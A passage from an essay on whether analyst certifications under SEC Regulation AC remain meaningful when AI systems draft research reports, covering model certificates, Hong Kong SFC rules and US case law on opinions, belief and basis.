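Whether that would be unfair depends on the error. If a draft misstates last year's revenue, the analyst can look up the figure in the company's filings. An analyst who had time to check and didn't deserves some of the blame, unlike an operator whose control room lacks the necessary gauge. Other errors may be impossible for the analyst to see. A system might value every company in an industry slightly too highly, a pattern that only shows up across hundreds of reports. The firm or its supplier could find it, but an analyst who covers fifteen companies probably could not. The idea of a crumple zone fits this second kind of error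 much better, because the analyst has real power over the report but very little over the system that drafted it.

### One minute for the certificate

The SEC's own estimates seem to support the critics. In 2003, its staff allowed one minute per report for the certificate, which added up to 22,930 hours a year. They valued an hour of an analyst's time at $121.50, so each certificate cost about two dollars.

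The SEC staff's one-minute estimate covered only the time needed to add a short statement to a finished report, so it doesn't show that the SEC expected analysts to review a report that quickly. The staff made the estimate because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to estimate how long people will spend supplying the information that a rule demands.

The estimate is still informative because the SEC expected any costs to brokers beyond the paperwork to be minimal. It evidently thought that certification would add hardly any work to what analysts already did. This was reasonable if the signer had written the report, because authors usually know whether they believe what they wrote.

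The low estimate is harder to reconcile with the SEC's hope that analysts would check the basis for their recommendations more carefully. Ten extra minutes of checking per report would have cost about $28 million a year by the staff's figures, roughly six times their estimate for the whole rule. Even with the 657,000 reports assumed in the SEC's original proposal, less than half the final count, it would have cost about $13 million. Either the SEC left this cost out or it did not expect much extra checking.

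The SEC's estimate for the whole rule has changed little, from 38,954 hours in 2003 to 41,384 in its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2024). Adding the statement takes no longer when an AI system has drafted the report. But the signer may now not have done the work of forming an opinion, which the SEC could leave out of its calculation in 2003. The certificate does not require anyone to record how long the signer spent on the report or what the signer checked.

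### Formalities that carry penalties

Defenders of the signature can accept much of this and still want to keep the signature. The formalities of getting married also take only a few minutes, but people think hard beforehand because of what follows. If analysts can lose their careers over a false certificate, they have a reason to read the draft carefully, ask for more time and sometimes refuse to sign.

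Some evidence from other workplaces supports this. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, found that people described checking AI output when they expected someone outside to challenge it. A sales and marketing lead said that even when the output seemed right, it was necessary to find references "to defend what it has outputted". These are self-reports, and they concern expected challenges rather than signatures. They suggest that a certificate will encourage checking only if analysts think a client or regulator might question it. This reply therefore depends heavily on how often regulators have penalized false certificates.

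A penalty also cannot give analysts abilities or time they lack. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Raising the penalty then makes the job more frightening without making the report more accurate. A higher penalty can still help indirectly if analysts refuse to sign until the firm gives them better conditions, provided they can refuse without losing their jobs.

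Defenders also overstate their case when they argue that nobody would be answerable without the signature. The firm would remain responsible for its research under FINRA's rules and the anti-fraud laws. Removing the signature would still mean losing a named person who has vouched for believing the opinion and who could have stopped the report. That loss is real, especially if the alternative is a corporate statement that no individual has to stand behind. But Green's main proposal is to make institutions justify their tools, and Baum and Laux want to add independent oversight. A firm could do both while its analysts continued to sign.

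### Facts that would settle the disagreement

Firms could start by using their editing records to count how often analysts change or reject AI drafts. That count would be ambiguous by itself, because an analyst who changes nothing may be careless or may have received a good draft, and one who changes a great deal may only be adjusting the style. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for explicit tests of reviewers' power instead of the bare claim that a human is involved. A firm could run such a test by planting known errors in some drafts before review, counting how many the analysts corrected, and removing the rest before publication. If analysts under normal deadlines missed most of the serious errors, it would be hard to argue that their approval controlled the content.

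To find out whether the signature itself helps, the firm could ask some analysts to review drafts under their own names and others to review similar drafts anonymously, with the same time and information. Defenders of the signature should expect the named reviewers to catch more errors. If both groups did equally well, the review would be useful but the signature would add little to it.

An analyst can correct every figure in a report and still have no opinion of the company, so catching errors is only part of what the certificate covers. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), which discusses scientists who use AI to write peer reviews, argues that accountability depends on whether the reviewer understood and endorsed the judgments and could defend them. A supervisor could question an analyst about a recommendation shortly after publication, without letting the analyst consult the draft.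 Analysts who could explain the rating and the main risks could reasonably call the view they signed their own, even if an AI wrote the first draft.

The remaining facts concern power inside the firm: how many analysts have refused to sign an AI draft, whether those who refused lost pay or coverage afterwards, and whether the firm responded to a serious error by correcting the system and the deadlines or only by disciplining the signer. A firm where nobody has refused may have excellent drafts, so the number of refusals means little without the results of the planted-error test. But if analysts miss most planted errors, never refuse a draft and take the blame alone when one goes wrong, the critics' description fits that firm.

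## The view that the firm should certify the model instead

If analysts often cannot form their own view of an AI draft, a firm could stop asking them to claim one. The firm would instead say that a machine produced the report and certify that the report accurately reflects the machine's output. This model certificate would replace the analyst's personal certificate. The SEC has allowed a version of it since 2003 for research that comes from formulas.

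### The exception for quantitative models

When the SEC proposed Regulation AC in 2002, the discount broker Charles Schwab was already giving clients stock ratings produced by a model. In a comment letter, Charles Schwab (2002) explained that the model scored more than 3,000 shares on 24 criteria with fixed weights, then graded them on a curve, from an A for the top 10% to an F for the bottom 10%. No analyst followed the companies, and the grades reflected nobody's personal view of them. In an earlier letter about the industry's own research rules, Charles Schwab had written that it was unclear "who, if anyone," counted as the research analyst. It now proposed that the firm certify that the views in such a report "are derived from the firm's systematic quantitative research model".

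The SEC largely agreed. It wrote that if a report has no identified analyst because it comes from the firm's quantitative or technical model, the firm itself may certify that the views accurately reflect its model and that none of the firm's compensation is related to the specific recommendations. But if the firm ties an analyst's pay to the model's performance, the analyst must certify personally. In the SEC's reasoning, such pay shows that the report is a product of the analyst's subjective views, expressed through the model's design.

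This is stricter than the ordinary rule on pay, under which a bonus for good recommendations does not count. If the stricter rule were applied to AI, an engineer who writes a research system's instructions and earns a bonus when its recommendations do well might have to sign thousands of reports on companies the engineer has never looked at.

Regulators were wary of taking a firm's word that its research had no analyst. In March 2004, the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers warned that many "quantitative" models used subjective formulas that individuals could manipulate to get a particular result. Schwab had asked them the month before whether the designers of its model were research analysts under their rules, which restricted analysts' personal trading. In their August reply, now available as FINRA's *Interpretive Letter to Mark W. Riepe, Charles Schwab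 & Co., Inc* (2004), the two staffs concluded that the ratings were research reports but that no individual designer was primarily responsible for them.

The staffs relied on how little anyone could influence a grade. The designers worked in Chicago, while technicians in San Francisco ran the model and had no say over its inputs. Three outside providers supplied all the data, and Schwab had fixed even the definition of earnings per share in advance. A committee of three senior research staff and a compliance official controlled changes to the formula, and the designers could not be members. Each share's grade also depended on the scores of all the others, so nobody could realistically predict it. The letter applied only to Schwab and expressly did not address Regulation AC, but it shows what persuaded regulators that a research report had no analyst behind it.

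### Whether a language model qualifies

A language model is not obviously a "quantitative or technical model". Here "technical" refers to the study of price and trading patterns, not to technology in general. Charles Schwab's guide for investors, *Schwab Equity Ratings Foundations*, warns that the firm's ratings may not capture qualitative influences such as a change of management or a new law. An AI draft can discuss such influences. A twelve-page case that a new chief executive will turn a retailer around looks much more like the research that the SEC wanted a person to vouch for than like a list of stock ratings.

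The model may not be the firm's own. Even Schwab's ratings now come from an affiliated investment adviser, according to Charles Schwab's staff profile *Adam Lynch*. A broker that licenses a language model would be certifying a system that an unrelated company built and can change.

The harder question is whether such a report has a responsible analyst. Regulation AC requires a certificate from the natural person "primarily responsible for the preparation of the content", and the answer depends on which part of that phrase the reader emphasizes.

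If the emphasis is on responsibility, someone always qualifies. A person at the firm decides to cover the company, sets the system to work and releases the result, and that person answers for the preparation much as a builder answers for subcontractors' work. *Quantitative Investment Models* (2017), a law review article, argues similarly that investment advisers, not models, exercise discretion. But if general responsibility were enough, the exception would never apply. Schwab's committee was responsible for its ratings in the same broad sense, and the SEC still accepted that research of that kind could have no identified analyst.

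If the emphasis is on preparation, an AI system that gathered the facts, built the forecast and wrote the text did most of that work, and it is not a natural person. The firm could then use a model certificate. Read literally, the rule might not require even that, because it applies only to a report "prepared by a research analyst", and the exception for models appears only in the SEC's explanation of the rule. But the SEC can hardly have meant to leave research without an analyst uncertified, since it offered the firm's certificate as the solution for such research.

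The word "primarily" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the person did most of the work, or only that they did more than anyone else at the firm. In the second sense, an analyst who spent half an hour reading the draft could be primarily responsible for it, because no other human worked on it.

The 2004 letter suggests a more practical test: whether any individual could shape the particular report. An analyst who selects the documents, rewrites the prompt when the first answer is poor and adjusts the rating has clearly shaped the report and should certify it personally. A firm that runs one fixed prompt on 3,000 companies every Monday and publishes all the results unedited has a better claim to the exception. By this test, most AI drafts that go to an analyst for approval would still need a personal certificate, because the analyst can change them.

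A firm could not have its analysts correct AI drafts, drop the bylines and certify the model instead, because removing analysts' names does not remove the SEC's requirement. The exception applies only if there is actually no responsible analyst.

Some AI research may need neither certificate. The SEC said in 2003 that an analysis prepared for one person, or for a group of fewer than fifteen, would generally not be a research report. At the time, such an analysis might have been a memo to a large client, but an AI system can write a separate analysis for each of 100,000 customers who ask about the same share. If each counts as a separate document, Regulation AC may not apply to any of them, although the SEC might well decide that they are one report in many versions.

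### What it means to reflect a model that varies

An examiner can easily check whether a report reflects a model like Schwab's by repeating the calculation, because the same data and weights always give the same grade. A language model, by contrast, writes a text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If an analyst asks the same system about the same company twice, the first answer may support a buy rating and the second a hold.

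A firm could take "accurately reflects the model" to mean only that it published an output unaltered. Even an unusual output would pass that test. Suppose a system recommends buying a certain share in 30% of runs. If the firm runs it ten times, the chance of at least one buy recommendation is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The firm could publish that recommendation and truthfully certify that it came from the model. Schwab's technicians could not have done this, because every run on the same data would have given the same grade. In 2004 the regulators found it reassuring that nobody could predict the model's results, but when results vary from run to run, a firm can keep running the model until it gets the result it wants.

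A stricter rule would require the published rating to be the one the system usually gives. The firm would then have to run the system many times. If 11 of 20 runs produce a buy rating, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. If the system is split almost evenly between buy and hold, it has no settled view for the report to reflect. Whoever chooses the buy version is then making the judgment, and looks very much like a responsible analyst.

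The model's rating can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In a November 2024 circular reprinted by ComplianceDirect (2024), Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) warned that language models may make different predictions from inputs with the same meaning. Lowering the temperature makes repeated runs agree more often, but it does not remove this sensitivity to wording. To give the certificate a definite meaning, the firm would have to specify the model version, prompt, settings and source documents. It would also have to show that reasonable changes of wording do not alter the rating, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

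### How the wording compares with a personal certificate

A Credit Suisse report by Jasani and Sen (2009) contains a typical personal certificate. Each analyst certifies that the views "accurately reflect his or her personal views" about the companies and securities he or she analyzes, and then makes a statement about pay. The SEC's version for firms keeps the words "accurately reflect" but replaces the personal views with the quantitative research model and the analyst's compensation with the firm's.

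Different evidence would prove each certificate false. A private email in which an analyst disparaged a company that the report praised could show that the personal certificate was false. To disprove a model certificate, an investigator would need to find a mismatch between the model's output and the published report. An email in which the head of research called the model a piece of junk would not be enough. Schwab's proposed wording, "derived from", would have been looser still, since a firm could derive a report from its model and then soften the conclusions.

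An analyst whose pay is linked to a recommendation can also disclose the link and still certify, but for the firm the SEC mentioned only a statement denying any such link. A firm whose income is related to a particular recommendation therefore seems unable to give a valid model certificate for that report.

### Reasons to prefer a model certificate

The simplest argument for having the firm certify the model is that such a certificate can be true. If an AI system did the analysis and the analyst only checked the figures, a statement about the analyst's personal views misleads readers about where the recommendation came from. Readers who know that a model produced it can ask how the model has performed, which is more useful than asking whether an analyst was sincere.

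A firm can also answer that question better than an analyst can, because a system that rates 3,000 shares produces a large sample of recommendations at once. According to its guide, Schwab adds a factor to its model only if the factor makes economic sense, has predicted returns strongly enough to cover trading costs, and does not largely duplicate existing ones. The guide also states what each grade predicts for the next twelve months, so anyone can later compare the shares graded A with those graded F.

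A language model is harder to test on past data. Text from 2025 may already contain a company's results for that year, so if a model trained on that text "predicts" them correctly, this is little evidence that it can forecast. The firm would have to rely mainly on recommendations made after the model's training ended, and repeat the test for each new version. Even so, the firm would learn more about the system's errors than analysts would by reading single drafts.

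The remaining argument is that the firm is the party that can fix the problem. It chooses the system, pays for it, and sets its instructions and the deadlines for review. If the system makes the same mistake in 400 reports, disciplining 30 analysts will not correct it. A model certificate places formal responsibility on the firm, which can correct it. The SEC could use its full powers to enforce the certificate, but a false one would give investors no new right to sue, just as with personal certificates.

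### What a model certificate leaves out

If the firm certifies the model, nobody's career depends on the certificate being true. An analyst who signs falsely may never work in the industry again, but a firm can usually pay a fine and continue. Much of the cost falls on shareholders, who had no part in the report. The analyst also loses the power to stop publication, though a principal must still approve research for retail customers.

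The certificate also doesn't show whether the model is any good. If a coding error makes a system treat loans as income, every report will overvalue companies with large debts and still accurately reflect the model. Personal certificates have a similar weakness, because an analyst can sincerely believe a foolish argument. But an analyst who has to certify a recommendation as a personal view may hesitate when it looks absurd. A firm that certifies only that its reports reflect the model has no such reason to hesitate, although FINRA's separate requirement of a reasonable basis for each rating still applies.

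The most serious objection concerns conflicts of interest, which are the reason Regulation AC exists. Schwab said in its 2002 letter that it did no traditional investment banking. A full-service firm does, and it would be configuring the model that rates its banking clients. It might instruct the system to give more weight to long-term growth than to current losses, a respectable position in finance that also favors young companies wanting to sell shares through the firm's bankers. No analyst would have to lie, and investigators would find no gap between private and published opinions. Replacing the personal certificate with a model certificate would remove an individual's word as a check on pressure from the firm and rely instead on the word of the party with the conflict.

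The firm's statement about its compensation offers some protection, but it may be hard to apply. Banking fees seldom depend openly on one rating, and a firm could sincerely deny any link while its model's settings favored its banking clients as a group. Schwab's 2004 arrangement offers a better safeguard because it separated the people who designed the model from those who ran it and those who approved changes. A bank using model certificates could keep its investment bankers out of all three jobs and record every change to the prompts. Outsiders could also test whether the system rates banking clients more generously than similar companies. Without such safeguards, the model certificate suits a firm like Schwab much better than it suits the banks whose conduct led to the rule.

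### Hong Kong's combination of both

The SFC's circular of November 12, 2024 requires firms both to control the model and to have a person check its reports. The SFC had found licensed firms using language models for tasks that included generating research reports, and it classed investment research, advice and recommendations for clients as high-risk uses.

Senior managers must oversee the system for as long as the firm uses it. The firm must validate the system before approving it and again after any material change, and where practicable the validators should be separate from the developers. Tests must cover the whole process from the user's input to the final output, and the firm must document the results. A firm that buys a finished product and only adjusts settings such as temperature is exempt from the rules on development, but it must still follow those on validation and monitoring.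 Even if the supplier discloses little about the model, the firm must assess whether its output suits the intended use.

For high-risk uses, the firm must also test whether the output is robust to changes in the prompt, and a person must review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. The law firm Freshfields reads this as requiring a review of all output before anyone acts on it. A&O Shearman's summary, *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*, notes that requiring human review of all output may be impractical for some activities, such as monitoring staff communications. Research reports are easier to review because they are finished documents that someone can read before publication.

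The division of labor makes sense because a reviewer can catch wrong figures, and validation can catch errors that show up only across many reports. The SFC told firms to keep testing even when a person reviews every output, so it evidently did not expect the reviewer to catch everything. The circular therefore requires more evidence of accuracy than Regulation AC does, but it does not require the reviewer to agree with the recommendation, so a report could comply even if nobody believes it.

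The SFC's AI measures in the first half of 2026 dealt with other matters. HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026), which the four financial regulators issued in March, widened a scheme for testing the technology. The law firm Davis Polk summarized the SFC's June circular in *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026).

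On November 2, the SFC published its first survey of AI use, covering 20 large institutions and 78 affiliated licensed firms. Thirty percent of the institutions already used AI agents and another 25% were testing them, according to 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026). Preparing content was one of the main uses. The article quotes the SFC's chair, Kelvin Wong, as saying that firms can delegate functions but cannot outsource responsibility.

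The SFC plans further guidance on AI agents. Its chief executive, Julia Leung, said that human review of every intermediate step was impractical, according to 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026). The guidance will set out principles for keeping people accountable across the whole workflow, with stricter safeguards for investment advice than for back-office tasks. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* that the guidance will also preserve human oversight.

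Leung also warned that agents can accumulate and amplify errors over many steps. If an agent misreads a loan agreement early on and builds a forecast on the mistake, a person who checks only the finished report may miss the error because the numbers are consistent with one another. The firm would have to catch such errors by testing the system or by having someone check the early steps that matter most to the rating.

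## When a certificate is false: belief and basis

In Hong Kong, a reviewer can pass an AI-drafted report without believing its recommendation, but a US analyst who certifies a recommendation without believing it makes a false statement. An analyst can also believe a recommendation for no good reason, which the certificate's wording does not cover. US courts therefore consider separately whether the speaker held a published opinion when stating it (belief) and whether the speaker had the grounds a reader would assume (basis). A fluent AI draft makes it easy to believe an opinion without having those grounds, because it can convince someone who has checked nothing.

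### Opinions the speaker does not hold

The leading case on insincere opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia Bankshares, Inc. v. Sandberg* (1991). It arose under Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 14a-9, which forbid misleading statements in requests for proxies (permission to vote a shareholder's shares). In 1986 a holding company sought to buy out the roughly 2,000 minority shareholders of a Virginia bank at $42 a share. The bank's directors urged them to vote for the deal and described the price as "high". Sandberg, a shareholder, sued, and the jury found that her shares should have brought $60 each.

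The directors argued that "high" was too vague to count as a statement of fact. The Court held that a statement of belief makes two factual claims, one about what the speaker thinks and one about the subject. Ordinary evidence could contradict the claim about the price. The bank's real estate had risen in value, for example, and the holding company dominated the thin market that had set the share price.

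The Court added, however, that disbelief alone does not support a lawsuit under Section 14(a). If the directors had privately thought $42 too low but the price had in fact been high, shareholders could not have sued over the directors' insincerity. The Court did not want lawsuits based only on what somebody had secretly thought. Sandberg lost anyway, on the separate ground that the merger did not legally need the minority's votes.

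This limit does not carry over easily to Regulation AC. The directors' statement was partly about a price, so it could be accurate about the price even if they did not mean it. The first part of an analyst's certificate is only about the analyst's own views, so disbelief makes that whole part false. The Court's worry about nuisance suits also matters less here, because only regulators can enforce Regulation AC.

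### Opinions without grounds

The basis test developed in cases about securities salesmen. *New and Comprehensive Duties of Securities Sellers to Investigate*, a law review note, traces its growth to a 1963 appeals court decision about Berko, a salesman in a "boiler room" (a high-pressure sales office) whose employer gave him fraudulent brochures. The SEC faulted Berko for predicting a price rise without an adequate basis. It did not matter whether the stock was any good, or that the customer had taken the prediction as only an opinion.

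*Hanly v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a 1969 Second Circuit decision, contains the best-known statement of the duty. Five salesmen had recommended shares in U.S. Sonics, an electronics company that was insolvent and had never made an annual profit. One of them, Gladstone, had a 14-page report that predicted a bright future for the company. The report contained no financial statements, and nobody had told him who wrote it. Another, Stutzmann, relied on the same report and on what two colleagues had told him.

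The court upheld the SEC's decision to bar the men from the industry, one of them for only 60 days. It held that anyone who recommends a security implies that he has made a reasonable investigation and that the recommendation rests on it. A salesman has to analyze sales literature and "must not blindly accept recommendations made therein". Small, new companies require more investigation than established ones. A salesman who lacks essential information should tell the customer so and explain the risk. The case arose under the anti-fraud provisions in Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, Sections 10(b) and 15(c)(1) of the 1934 Act, and Rule 10b-5.

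An unsigned 14-page report with a confident forecast is a fairly close precedent for an AI draft. But the salesmen knew that Sonics was in poor financial condition and did not tell their customers, and Gladstone said the stock would make Xerox "look like a standstill". The court therefore did not have to decide how to treat someone who passes on such a report honestly. In *Kahn v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a salesman pleaded good-faith reliance on literature supplied to him. But the literature in the record had not yet appeared when he spoke to the customer, and the SEC found him at best "grossly careless" about whether he had an adequate basis.

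A warning label may not help much either. In *Hiller v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, which applied *Hanly* a year later, the court quoted the SEC's observation that an unconfirmed report "gains in authority and credibility" when a firm's representatives pass it on, even if they tell customers that it is unconfirmed. The firm had underwritten the shares, which made its position worse, but the reasoning would also apply to a brokerage firm that publishes a buy rating under its own name with a note that an AI system wrote the text.

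The *Hanly* court accepted that the implied promise of an adequate basis might bind less strictly when an investor sues for damages. It also held that the SEC did not have to prove intent to defraud, but in 1980 the Supreme Court decided in *Aaron v. SEC* that the SEC must prove intent under Section 10(b) and one part of Section 17(a). Negligence is enough under the rest of Section 17(a). Lower courts generally treat recklessness as a form of intent. An honest but careless analyst therefore faces less risk under Section 10(b) now than under *Hanly*.

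### Facts inside opinions and facts left out

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) deals with both tests. The case concerned Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over the registration statement a company files before selling securities to the public, without having to show intent to deceive. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing home residents, had written that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued.

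Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, began with the belief test. A sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Her example was a chief executive who says, "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available on the market". If a competitor's TVs have higher resolution and she doesn't know it, her statement is still true because she believes it. If she does know, she has misstated a fact about what she believes.

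An opinion can also contain a fact. Suppose the executive says she believes her televisions are the best because the company uses a patented technology that its competitors do not have. If there is no such patent, her sentence contains an untrue statement of fact, even if she is sincere. This matters for research reports because most of the pages behind a rating give reasons of this kind.

The funds had conceded that Omnicare was sincere, and its two sentences contained no embedded facts, so the remaining question was what Omnicare had omitted. Kagan wrote that a reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker formed it. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer, or has ignored its lawyers' contrary advice, the statement can mislead even though the company believes it. A more specific opinion implies that more work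 went into forming it. If an executive says she believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse, listeners will assume she checked more closely than if she had said there were enough to meet demand. By that reasoning, a price target of $50 implies more work than a remark that the shares look cheap.

The Court also limited this kind of claim. A company need not disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, such as one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues approved. Investors must identify particular facts about the speaker's inquiry or knowledge whose omission made the opinion misleading in context. That context includes any hedges and the customs of the industry. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this standard to the allegation that a lawyer had warned Omnicare about one of its contracts.

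Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed with the majority about whose standard of inquiry should count. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert's judgment of how much investigation the question needs, so an expert's opinion would imply only that the expert considered the basis sufficient. The majority replied that a speaker's special knowledge gives listeners more reason to assume solid grounds. Analysts are experts by profession, so under Scalia's approach, an analyst who honestly thought that one reading of an AI draft was enough would not have misled anyone about the basis for the rating.

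*Omnicare* does not directly govern brokerage research, because a research report is not normally part of a registration statement. Bloomberg Law's article *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* discusses how hard it is to apply a Section 11 standard to Section 10 claims. Both Supreme Court cases are therefore better guides to what an opinion implies than to who can sue over a research report. *Hanly* is closer on its facts, since it concerned brokers' recommendations, and the SEC cited it when it adopted Regulation AC.

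### The promise the certificate leaves out

So anyone who makes a recommendation implicitly promises that they believe it and have grounds for it. Regulation AC makes only the promise about belief explicit, and the SEC left the one about grounds to the anti-fraud laws.

FINRA's rules add duties for the firm. Rule 2241 requires a reasonable basis for each rating, and a firm also needs procedures designed to ensure that the facts in its research come from reliable information. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires communications to provide a sound basis for evaluating the facts about a security. It also forbids a firm to distribute anything that it "knows or has reason to know" contains an untrue statement of a material fact. A firm can break that rule without lying if it publishes despite having good reason to suspect an error.

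### Four analysts and one draft

Suppose an AI system drafts a report on a food company whose shares trade at $40. It forecasts earnings of $2.50 a share and values the company at 20 times earnings, which gives a price target of $50. A "buy" rating requires an expected rise of at least 15% within a year, and this would be a rise of 25%. The forecast depends on a statement that the company's bank has extended its main loan at the old interest rate. Assume for now that everything in the draft is correct. At each of four firms that use the system, the responsible analyst receives this same draft and signs it.

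| Analyst | Is the certificate false? | Breach of another rule? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna disbelieves the draft | Yes | Yes | Whether it helps her that the share really is a buy |
| Ben has not read it | Almost certainly | Yes | Whether having no view is the same as disbelief |
| Clara read it and found it convincing, but checked nothing | Probably not | Probably | How far she may rely on a system her firm has tested |
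| David checked the sources and rebuilt the forecast | No | No | How much checking is enough |

Anna thinks the company is losing customers and has told a client to avoid its shares. Her certificate is false, and recommending a share she doesn't believe in can also violate the anti-fraud laws. Her best defense is that the recommendation was sound, so nobody was misled about the shares. *Virginia Bankshares* might support that defense in a private suit, but it offers little protection against the SEC under Regulation AC, because what she certified was her own belief.

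Ben's case is less familiar because he has no hidden opinion. He doesn't know that the report mentions a loan, so he can hardly hold a view about it, even if he says he trusts the system and therefore believes whatever the report contains. In *Virginia Bankshares*, the U.S. Supreme Court described a statement of belief as expressing what is "consciously on the speaker's mind". The certificate covers all the views in the report, so it isn't enough for Ben to have seen the rating in an email and agreed with it. A lawyer could point out that the decided cases concern people who disbelieved what they said, not people who had no opinion. *Omnicare* weakens that argument, because the Court wrote that every opinion affirms that the speaker "actually holds the stated belief", and Ben doesn't. He also fails the basis test, because *Hanly* does not allow a salesman to make reckless statements about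 matters he is ignorant of.

Clara read all twelve pages, found the argument convincing and now thinks the share is a buy. If a view formed this way counts as personal, her certificate is true. But she has a problem with the basis test, because she implied that she had made a reasonable investigation when she had only read the draft. Under *Hanly* and the SEC's decision on Berko, she could not defend herself by showing that the recommendation happened to be good.

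Suppose the statement about the loan is wrong, and the company's latest filing shows that the bank has only agreed to talks. A new loan at a higher rate would cut earnings to $2.10 a share. At 20 times earnings, the target falls to $42, a rise of 5%, and the share is no longer a buy. Clara's certificate is still true, because she believed every word when she signed. But the report contains an untrue statement of fact that anyone could have caught by reading the filing, and her firm probably had reason to know it was untrue.

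Clara's strongest defense is that the system deserved her trust. Nobody knew who had written the report in *Hanly*, whereas Clara's firm may have compared thousands of the system's statements with company filings and found very few errors. In a footnote to *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that investors might sometimes expect a company to rely on regulators' advice or consistent industry practice instead of its own legal inquiry. A court could treat a well-tested AI system similarly. The rating may even satisfy FINRA's rule if Clara doesn't know its basis, because the rule requires the rating to have a reasonable basis but does not require the analyst personally to know what it is. *Hanly* is a greater obstacle to her defense because it places the duty to investigate on the person who makes the recommendation. None of these authorities settles whether a firm's testing of its software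 can count as its analyst's investigation.

The answer could also change over time. *Omnicare* ties an opinion's implied grounds to what reasonable investors, who take account of industry custom, expect. Most readers probably still assume that a named analyst has looked at the company's filings. If unchecked AI drafts became common and investors knew it, the same signature would imply less work, and Clara would mislead fewer people. A firm could speed up this change by disclosing that the analyst had not verified the draft. The disclosure would answer a complaint about omitted facts, but the firm would still need a reasonable basis for the rating.

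David found the loan extension in the company's filing, built his own forecast and arrived at earnings of $2.45 a share, for a target of $49. He passes both tests. If the share price falls by half next month, his opinion will have been wrong but not false. Whether he can sign the draft's target of $50 depends on what he believes. If he regards $50 as a fair estimate within the range of his own forecast, he can sign the draft as it stands, but if he thinks the right figure is $49, he should change it first. If the loan had not been extended, he would have found out and could not honestly have signed a buy rating.

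### Whether a view can come from a draft

Clara's certificate is true only if a person can hold a view that came from reading a draft. In one sense people clearly can, since they believe their own dates of birth only because somebody told them. Philosophers call this belief on testimony, meaning belief that rests on another's word instead of one's own observation or reasoning.

The classic philosophical dispute about testimony concerns when such belief is reasonable. David Hume argued in 1748 that we should trust witnesses only as far as experience has shown witnesses of that kind to be reliable. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe one another, and that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. Neither denied that the listener ends up with a real belief, so their dispute is closer to the basis test than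 to the belief test. *Hanly* holds brokers to something like Hume's rule. Reid's rule would be hard to extend to an AI draft, because it relies on a human inclination to honesty that a language model may not share.

However, a "view" can mean more than a belief. Someone who has read twenty enthusiastic reviews may believe that a film is excellent, but if a friend asks for their own view, the honest reply is that they haven't seen it. A buy rating is partly a view in this sense. An analyst can rely on somebody else for a plain fact, such as whether the bank extended the loan. But whether the company deserves a price of 20 times its earnings is a judgment, and an analyst who accepts that figure only because the system produced it is passing on the system's judgment.

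Reading a report can also give someone reasons for its conclusion. A student who follows a proof in a textbook believes the theorem for reasons she understands, although someone else discovered them. Likewise, if Clara followed the argument from the loan to the earnings to the target and it convinced her, she holds her view for reasons she understands. She took the facts on trust but made the inference herself. If she had skipped to the rating and accepted it because the system is usually right, she would believe the share was a buy, but none of her reasons would be about the company.

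Regulation AC does not define "personal views", and under the SEC's guidance on supervisors' edits, the only test is whether the analyst still believes the final report. The best reading is that the analyst must understand the main reasons in the report and accept them as good reasons for the rating, but need not have thought of them first or verified every fact behind them. The certificate covers the analysis as well as the rating, so an analyst who accepts the rating on trust and cannot follow the reasoning has no view on much of what the certificate covers. If "personal" required independent verification, the analyst would also be making a promise about the grounds for the views, which the SEC deliberately left to other rules.

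A serious objection to this reading is that a skillful draft may convince a reader of almost anything, so Clara's agreement might reflect the quality of the prose more than the merits of the company. If experiments show that drafts shift their readers' opinions, investors will learn less from her certificate than they suppose. The certificate would still be true, because people often hold sincere opinions for poor reasons. But sincerity is weak evidence of sound research when the same document supplies both the opinion and the reasons for it.

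An analyst also cannot create a belief by signing. A defense lawyer may accept a client's story for the purposes of a trial without believing it, and an analyst may similarly accept an AI draft as the firm's position. Under the *Janus* test of final authority, the signature makes the analyst answerable for the statement, but it does not make the statement true. An investigator might expose Anna with the message to her client, and Ben with a record showing that he never opened the file. But an analyst who accepted the draft without ever believing it might leave the same records as Clara.

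## How often false certificates have been punished

Regulators have seldom brought a case over a false certificate, so they have seldom had to distinguish an analyst like Clara from one who never believed the draft. Since Regulation AC took effect in April 2003, the SEC seems to have punished only one analyst for certifying a view he did not hold. It could prove the case because he had told colleagues why he kept the rating.

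### Charles Grom and Big Lots

Charles Grom covered the discount retailer Big Lots for Deutsche Bank's US brokerage. On March 29, 2012, he published a report rating the retailer's shares a "buy" and certified that the report reflected his personal views. But according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Analyst Issued Stock Rating Inconsistent With Personal View*, he indicated on internal calls with research and sales staff that he had not downgraded the shares because he wanted to maintain his relationship with the company's management.

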